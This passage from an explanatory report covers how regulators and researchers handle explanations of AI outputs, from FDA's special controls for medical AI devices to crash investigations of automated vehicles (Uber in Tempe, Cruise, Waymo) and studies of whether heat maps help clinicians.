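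It measured this in 746 patients at three hospitals that had supplied no training patients. Three physicians reviewed each patient's full record, without seeing the score, and decided whether the patient had sepsis within 24 hours. The main results cover 698 of the patients:

| Category | Score | Patients | With sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 12.2 | 232 | 7 | 3% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 | 13% |
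| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 | 37% |
| Very high | 87.2 and above | 33 | 23 | 70% |

A randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time, and the target was 75%. FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low category, because a low score could delay treatment. The summary includes a further analysis of these patients. None of them died in hospital, and one went to intensive care within 24 hours.

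Of the study's 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had it before the score was available, so the software detected existing sepsis more often than it predicted new cases. Prenosis computed the scores afterwards from stored records and blood samples. No doctor used them to treat anyone, so the study could not show whether the list of contributing measurements helps doctors or misleads them.

The sample screen lists a white blood cell count of 11.5, slightly above the usual range, among the measurements that lowered the imaginary patient's score. This is probably because SHAP compares the patient with the average training patient, who was in hospital with a suspected infection and probably had a higher count. The summary cautions that clinically abnormal values may contribute little, but a hurried doctor could still read the entry as a sign that the count is normal.

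FDA did not require this display. The special controls in its order, section 880.6316, call for the "information necessary to interpret the output" and list items that are the same for every patient, so the natural reading is that FDA wanted only basis information. The list begins with "including", which leaves some room for a different reading. A patient's lawyer might argue that nobody can interpret a score of 92 without knowing what produced it.

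A later maker that leaves out the display of contributions would still have to show that its product is substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore. FDA might ask about the omission then, but the special controls would not require FDA to do so.

### The special controls compared

Between 2018 and 2024 the requirements grew, though not in the direction of output explanations.

| Special controls | Retinal software (2018) | Triage software (2018) | Sepsis software (2024) |
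|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the algorithm for FDA | Full technical characterisation | Each major component and any limitations | No separate item |
| Results for subgroups of patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests with users | Effect of the training programme | No | Safe use and correct interpretation |
| Plan to monitor performance after sale | No | No | Yes |
| Output explanation | No | No | No |

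The monitoring plan is the largest addition. The maker of sepsis software must watch for changes in performance at real hospitals, identify their sources, and have procedures for telling users how well the product currently performs. Accuracy might drop, for example, because a hospital changed the laboratory machine that measures one of the inputs. To trace the drop to that machine, the maker needs to know how the model uses the input. Feature contributions such as SHAP values could help, but FDA lets the maker choose the method.

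FDA has continued to write separate controls for each type of device. In June 2026 it created a type for machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images and comes with a predetermined change control plan (FDA, 2026). Such a plan describes future modifications that FDA accepts in advance, so the maker can carry them out without a new application. IDx's 2018 protocol was meant only to identify the changes that would require the company to go back to FDA.

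### How many image products offer any explanation

From January 2016 to October 2023, FDA cleared 104 distinct products that use modern AI to help interpret medical images, some of them more than once. Most offered no explanation, mainly because 59% of the products were triage software, which can only flag a case. The next largest group, at 19%, marks suspicious regions for a doctor to consider. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage software, while the 14 for breast cancer ranged from triage to combined detection and diagnosis.

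Products that offered something beyond their result usually showed a location, with a box or a heat map. Five products described a finding in words, such as "round", and five gave measurements, such as its size. One showed the doctor similar cases from the training data. None offered a counterfactual explanation, which in imaging means altering the picture just enough to reverse the result, so that the doctor can see what the model responded to.

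Even these numbers are too high, because they include boxes as explanations. A box shows the radiologist where the software found something, so the radiologist can look there and disagree, but it doesn't show why the software considered the spot suspicious. For a product whose task is to find lesions, the box is the answer itself. Only a small part of the 104 would qualify as giving an output explanation in the strict sense.

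The market has grown considerably since then. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 1,430 authorised AI devices by December 2025, 76% of them in radiology. FDA's own list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that image analysis that produces measurements was still the most common use, but that its share had recently fallen. It classified devices by clinical and AI-related features, so it does not update the count of explanations. The proportions from 2023 may therefore be out of date, although the definition of triage software, which accounts for most of the unexplained results, has not changed.

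If test results are to replace explanations, it matters what the makers tested. IDx, Prenosis and Viz.AI compared their software with the judgement of experts, and Viz.AI also measured time saved. None of the three measured whether patients kept their sight or survived because a hospital used the product. Only 3 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Accurate software can fail to help patients if doctors ignore it or follow it when it is wrong.

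### What public summaries cannot show

The special controls are public in full, so FDA certainly did not require an output explanation for these three types of device. It is much less clear what the makers told FDA in private. Viz.AI had to supply a detailed description of every major component of its algorithm, but the public version is two short, partly redacted paragraphs. IDx had to characterise its algorithms fully, but readers of the public summary learn only that the software can analyse features important to specialists. Either company may have sent FDA heat maps to show that its software responded to the disease, and FDA's reviewers may have asked for such evidence in correspondence that remains confidential.

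Some gaps are deliberate because FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publication. It marks each removal "(b) (4)", after the relevant exemption in US freedom of information law. FDA removed the performance goals from the ContaCT summary, so readers learn that sensitivity and specificity exceeded the goals but cannot judge how demanding FDA was. The IDx-DR summary does include its goals.

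Others look like mistakes. The IDx-DR summary gives two different breakdowns of the 73 participants left out of the analysis. In one passage, the reading centre could not grade 40 of them and the software gave no usable result for 33. In another, the numbers are 35 and 38. The difference hardly affects the conclusion about the device. The ImmunoScore summary has a more serious discrepancy. The text describes the three validation hospitals as independent of the sites that Prenosis used to train and tune the model, but a table in the same document lists two of the three as tuning sites. The patients used for validation may well have been different from those used for tuning, in which case the test was still fair, though less independent than the text suggests. Someone with the full submission could check this in a few minutes.

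These weaknesses also affect surveys of AI devices. The count of explanations in image products relies mostly on public summaries, so a product that shows users a heat map would count as unexplained if its summary didn't mention the heat map. IntuitionLabs notes that FDA finds entries for its list of AI devices by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries, and does not consider the list comprehensive. Researchers have also scored how much the summaries disclose.

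Some future products might have no such summary. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) sought comments on a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software. Under the proposal, a company with one clearance for a radiology AI product could sell later products of the same or a related type without a new 510(k) application. The special controls would still apply, and the company would have to adopt measures on transparency, training and monitoring after sale. But FDA would not see the test results for those later products before doctors began to use them.

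## From 2018: Authorities ask vehicle makers to account for crashes

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber car running the company's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with such a car. A human operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

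The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company or order a recall. Its account of the Tempe crash shows how much investigators can explain from a good event record.

### What the Uber car recorded

Uber gave the investigators data from the whole 39-minute trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. The NTSB used this material to compile a timeline of how the system classified Herzberg, the path it predicted for her and the actions it planned.

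| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Treats it as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Treats it as a new object |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the next lane | None |
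| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Treats it as a new object |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm; plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

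The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg and at 39 mph when it hit her. It began to slow because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that it assigned to each type of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded those earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

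Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. Uber had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and the company trained them for it.

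The last 1.2 seconds of the timeline show a separate problem with braking. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the software waited one second after recognising an emergency before it would brake hard. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact slower and less dangerous.

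Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds shows that the car could have stopped in time if it had recognised her sooner. At 43 mph, it needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit. It was still about 45 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, but little more than 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds.

### What the investigators left unexplained

NTSB did not establish why the perception software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, and its report does not trace the error to the training data or to anything inside the model. The investigators treated misclassification as an expected limitation of an experimental system and faulted Uber for not guarding against it. They identified the discarded positions, the missing goal and the rule against braking to soften an impact without knowing why the classifier failed.

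Uber could also correct these faults without that knowledge. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a reclassification, and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. An explanation of the misclassification would still have been useful, because the same weakness might have affected other people pushing bicycles or prams.

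The log showed that the software delayed braking for a second, but only Uber could explain why. The company told investigators that it had been concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

Recorded data also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the system. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

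Investigators also considered Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle supported it.

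All of this depended heavily on Uber's cooperation. NTSB used Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, which held between 8 and 15 seconds of data, to check Uber's account of the car's movements. The recorders did not contain the classifications or predicted paths, and Uber was the only source for those.

### Federal crash reports

NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require companies to submit a safety self-assessment, until then voluntary, before testing on public roads. The first general federal reporting requirement covered crashes instead. In June 2021, NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires makers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which a human must supervise.

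Companies must report a crash if the system was engaged within the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. These are the main criteria in Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, which also describes a plan to make the order a permanent regulation.

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they report other crashes of automated driving systems monthly. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the amendment significantly eases some obligations but keeps the basic structure. In a May 2026 notice on renewing the reports, NHTSA called these crashes a primary source of information about potential defects.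 *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, also describes mandatory reporting as essential to the agency's work.

NHTSA can learn from a report that it may need to investigate, but it learns little about the software. The company fills in the time, place, speed, road conditions and injuries, and writes a short narrative of what happened. It does not have to say what the system detected or why it acted as it did. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, and Tesla has regularly done so. Readers of the public data can then see, for example, that a car crashed into a stationary object, but not the company's description of how it happened.

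The reports can also be late or wrong. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after receiving reports of crashes that had happened months earlier. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. On its crash data page, NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes misclassified driver assistance as an automated driving system, or vice versa, so comparisons between the two need care.

### Defect investigations and recall reports

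Once NHTSA suspects a defect, it can ask much harder questions through an information request, which the maker must answer or face civil penalties. These requests usually cover complaints, crashes, design changes and the maker's own tests. They typically also ask for the maker's assessment of the alleged defect, including "the causal or contributory factor(s)" and "the failure mechanism(s)". The maker decides how deep this causal explanation goes, and much of the answer usually remains confidential.

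If the maker decides that a safety defect exists, it must file a recall report within five working days. Federal regulations require the report to describe the defect, its safety risk and the remedy, and to give a chronology of the events that led to the decision. NHTSA's form also has a space for the cause. These reports are the most useful published explanations in this area, though the entry for the cause may be only a sentence or two.

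Tesla's recall of more than two million cars in December 2023 is an example of such an explanation. NHTSA had begun investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance in 2021, after several cars hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but filed a recall report acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". On this account, the defect was that drivers could stop paying attention. Tesla did not have to explain in the report why the software failed to react to a parked fire engine. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

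Waymo's cars have no driver to blame, so its recalls have had to describe how the software behaves. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because earlier software could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA closed its investigation of those collisions and other unexpected behaviour in July. In October, it opened another into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the problem. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after an earlier software update. Such reports are a practical test of a company's explanation, because the behaviour should stop if the company has found the cause and fixed it. In January 2026, NTSB began its own investigation of the school bus incidents.

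NHTSA opened another Waymo investigation that month, after a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said publicly that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison helps show whether the car performed acceptably at the last moment, but it does not explain why the car was traveling at 17 mph on a street full of children, which investigators also needed to know.

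California has asked for explanations even when nobody crashed. Companies testing automated vehicles there have had to report every year how often the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety, events known as disengagements. They must describe the circumstances in language that a non-technical reader can understand, but many entries are generic. Waymo, for instance, has attributed disengagements to a "perception discrepancy", meaning that the system failed to perceive an object correctly. That description is broad enough to cover most of the Tempe timeline as well.

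Disengagements per mile are a poor measure of safety, because companies test on different roads and have some discretion over what counts as a disengagement. A company could also improve its rate by telling drivers to intervene later. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific reports on system failures.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

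On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her, trapped beneath it, about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. The car's collision software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the system would normally move the car out of the road.

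Cruise had all of this on video. More than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. In the meetings, Cruise staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the end of the video. It concluded that the staff had intended to rely on the video to disclose the dragging, and criticised Cruise's leadership for being adversarial towards regulators.

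The Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues California's permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

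The company's written crash reports had the same gap. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, and its first reports left out the dragging. Other penalties followed over the next year:

- In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.
- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
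- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept additional reporting and oversight.
- In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

The fines were small for Cruise, which had raised billions of dollars. Losing its permits did far more damage. The company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

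The car had stored what investigators needed, so a better recorder would not have helped. But regulators had no right to receive the complete record automatically, so they depended on what Cruise's employees chose to show and tell them. They caught the omission because several agencies were asking about the same crash and compared what they knew. Because of the Standing General Order, Cruise had also put its account in writing, which gave federal authorities something to prosecute.

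### What a vehicle has to store

Several authorities now require event records by law instead of relying on whatever a company keeps. California already had such a rule when Herzberg died, but it covered only deployed vehicles, not those still being tested.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the vehicle stores | System's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code | Binding for deployed vehicles | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | No |
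| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Time-stamped events, such as activation, requests to the driver and detected collisions | Short codes for some events |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Mandatory national standard since January 2026 | Events, and data on the system, driver, vehicle and surroundings | No |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Time-stamped events, and detailed data around a collision | No general account |

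UN Regulation 157, under which authorities approve automated lane-keeping systems, comes closest to requiring an explanation. When the system asks the driver to take over, for example, the recorder must store the reason from a list that includes system failure and driver unavailability. This helps establish who was responsible for driving. It would not have helped much in Tempe, where the important events were changes in classification and prediction, which are not on the list.

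The 2026 UN rules for automated driving systems in general also require a safety case, and they go further on recording. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, written from a British perspective, explains that the recorder logs time-stamped events to establish whether the system or a person was in control, and therefore who may be liable. When triggered by an event such as a collision, it also stores more detailed data, which regulators can use to compare what the system did with what it should have done. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarizes the UN's recommendations for these recorders, lists vehicle dynamics and sensor information among the detailed data.

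The UN experts on recorders also agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In Tempe, those images would have covered everything from the first detection onward. But investigators also need to know how the software interpreted the scene, which images don't show. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on recording "detected objects". Such data would show whether the system had detected a pedestrian.

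Regulators also have to decide what should trigger the detailed recording. The European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the seconds left before two road users would collide on their current courses. With this trigger, a car could keep a detailed record of near misses, which are much more common than collisions. Trade associations for vehicle makers and suppliers responded with a position paper, according to the list of documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

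The new UN regulation is not yet law anywhere. The UN notified member countries of the draft on July 30, 2026, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). China took part in the drafting but is writing its own national rule on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative said that rule is based on the parallel UN global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

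### The Molly problem

Most of these recording rules are based on what a vehicle can conveniently store. A group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, started instead from what people would want to know. In its thought experiment, an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. There are no witnesses, so any account of what happened has to come from the car.

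The group asked people what they would expect the software to recall. The results appear in ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a set of slides by the group's chair, Bryn Balcombe:

| What the software should recall | Share who expect it |
|---|---|
| Time and place of the collision | 99% each |
| Speed at the moment of collision | 98% |
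| Whether it detected Molly, and when | 96% each |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| When it identified the risk of collision | 93% |
| Whether it acted to reduce the risk | 97% |

The slides don't give the number of respondents, and people asked about a dead child may well say yes to every kind of record, but the list is still a good specification. Uber's data cover every item on it. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, never recognised her as a human, identified the risk at 1.2 seconds and planned to slow down at 0.2. All the questions concern what the system registered and did, so a maker could answer them for an opaque model without justifying the system's decision or revealing how the model works.

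To make the answers comparable between makers, the group designed a common data format, described in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022). The format has fields for the position, speed, size and type of each object the car detects. The type field is optional, so a car could follow the format without recording whether it classified Molly as a human. The standard list also has no field for the path the software predicted for each object, which was essential in Tempe.

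No authority appears to have made the Molly questions or the ITU format a legal requirement. The ITU published the format as a non-binding report, and in October 2022 the group proposed making it a formal ITU recommendation. Vehicle regulators have separately covered some of the same questions, since event records ordinarily include time, place, speed and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Whether the car recognised a human is the hardest question to find in the rules, and the 2026 proposal on detected objects addressed it most directly.

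The question may also become harder to answer. Uber's software detected, classified and predicted in separate stages, and each stage left an entry that a person could read. Some newer vehicles use end-to-end systems, in which a single trained model turns camera images into driving commands. Such a model doesn't have to label anything as a pedestrian or a bicycle, so there may be no classification to store.

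Japan has raised this problem with UN regulators. After consulting governments and industry, it reported broad agreement that UN Regulation 185 can apply to end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan now wants to explore using explainability to find the root cause of a failure and correct it, possibly by amending the regulation. A maker could train an end-to-end model to output the objects it detects alongside its driving commands. Investigators would then have to establish that the commands had actually depended on those objects.

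## From 2019: Researchers dispute and test the value of explanations in medicine

The FDA authorised its first AI devices for retinal screening and stroke alerts based on test results, without requiring explanations of their outputs. Some researchers think this is the right policy. Others think it lets companies sell hospitals opaque models when the hospitals could have had readable ones, or that it leaves doctors unable to catch a model's mistakes. Several experiments with clinicians have since tested some of these claims.

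### Validation before explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI overestimate how much doctors themselves can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they still give lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials disproved this theory.

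London concludes that where causes are only partly understood, carefully testing whether something works should come before explaining why. He would restrict each model to the specific task its developers have validated it for, and test it against standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease.

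Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar view in 2021. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) quotes their call for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. This means testing a model both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. The European Society for Organ Transplantation also wants trust to depend on performance, according to its position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*.

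A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a difficult case for this view. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have discharged people who badly needed treatment. Testing on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions were accurate. The researchers who described the problem preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

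London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who needs care. He is right, but somebody has to notice that these are different tasks. A trial in which the score decided where patients went would expose the mistake, but it might harm patients. Makers also seldom run such trials, so the validation London asks for goes well beyond what FDA has usually accepted.

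### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using opaque models for such decisions at all. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, the reader can't tell which 10% are wrong.

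This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, and is less convincing against SHAP, whose contributions always add up to the actual score. Rudin's other complaint, that explanations leave too much out, applies more widely. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither explains what the network did with the part of the image it used.

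Her main example of an alternative comes from criminal justice. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS, with more than 130 inputs, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

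- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences;
- of any age, with more than three previous offences.

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

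Rudin rejects the common belief among researchers that readable models are less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team found mistakes in the data partly because they could interpret the results, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. She concedes that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can build some readability into those models too. Her evidence is therefore weakest for models that analyse images, which most authorised AI devices do.

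Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. FDA's special controls for sepsis software include neither rule, although Sepsis ImmunoScore's 22 inputs are the kind of data for which Rudin would expect a readable model to do well. The weaker rule seems reasonable because it would test, for each product, whether using a readable model would reduce accuracy.

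### The case for explaining opaque models

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that the explanations are approximations. The Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an approximation can still improve a doctor's working understanding of a model, make the doctor and the model more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to experts who doubt that explanation techniques are reliable and question whether they belong in guidelines and standards.

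Boris Babic and colleagues object that the opaque model still makes the decision, whatever the readable approximation shows, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Defenders reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact.

Rudin herself describes a case that supports them, in which a neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of equipment. She writes that even an explanation of the opaque model would have exposed the problem. A developer can look at hundreds of heat maps and notice that many highlight the same corner of the image, whereas a doctor treating one patient depends on a single map being correct.

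The risk also depends on whether anyone checks the result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that operate autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. FDA has been more willing to rely on testing, even for autonomous software such as IDx-DR.

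### Whether heat maps find the disease

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods of making heat maps on chest X-rays. They compared how accurately the maps and human experts identified ten common conditions, such as lung lesions and enlarged heart structures, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Every method did worse than the radiologists, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* notes that Grad-CAM was the best of the seven but still differed significantly from the human benchmark.

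These results are a good reason not to use a heat map to confirm where the disease is. They are weaker evidence about whether the maps describe the model correctly. If a map highlights the patient's shoulder when the disease is in the lung, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may have used the shoulder.

Researchers also test whether the highlighted areas matter to the model. They start with a degraded image, restore the areas that the map ranks highest, and measure how quickly the model's original prediction returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports such a test on chest X-rays. A higher score means a faster return. The best method scored 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for areas chosen at random. The ranking of methods also contradicted the researchers' visual assessment of the maps, and they advise caution in using this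 measure. Researchers therefore don't yet have a dependable way to tell a good heat map from a bad one.

### Whether clinicians become more accurate

Between April 2022 and January 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran an online experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Each clinician assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions, and 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

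The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. Each participant saw three cases with biased predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

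Without a model, the clinicians got 73% of their judgements right. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, gives the changes from that baseline, here in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the standard model, the heat map was associated with an extra gain of only 1.5 points.

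The type of explanation can make a larger difference. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI tool. Radiologists had prepared both the advice and the explanations. Some participants saw a box around the region that supported the diagnosis, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes got 92.8% of the diagnoses right, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical images. They also spent about 19 seconds on the advice instead of 23. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much either type adds.

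Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not statistically significant, though a study of ten people could easily miss a small benefit. Some participants did worse with the explanation, and neither their age nor their experience predicted who would benefit.

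The published evidence as a whole looks more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies that measured clinical decision-making. Most of these studies compared clinicians' performance before and after they received AI assistance with explanations, so gains from the prediction can be wrongly attributed to the explanation. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians received AI assistance that included heat maps, but the assistance might have produced the whole gain without the heat maps. In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment, the error fell by 9.2 days, and the prediction accounted for 7.8 of them.

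### Whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes

Catching mistakes is the most important purpose of explanations for safety, and they have done poorly at it. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians who saw a heat map of a biased model were still 9.1 points less accurate than they had been alone. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to be obvious, because they highlighted areas unrelated to the patient's condition. The team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction. Most participants treated patients and did not specialise in reading scans, but many tools are sold to clinicians like them. The experiment was also a web survey, so its conditions differed from those on a hospital ward.

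The Johns Hopkins physicians received wrong advice on two of their eight cases. They diagnosed 23.6% of these cases correctly when the advice came with boxes and 26.1% when it came with typical images, a difference too small to be conclusive. With correct advice, they were right at least 85% of the time, a much clearer difference. Harder cases do not explain this drop, because the researchers gave correct advice on each case to some physicians and wrong advice to others. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. This finding supports FDA's cautious policy on software that marks scans.

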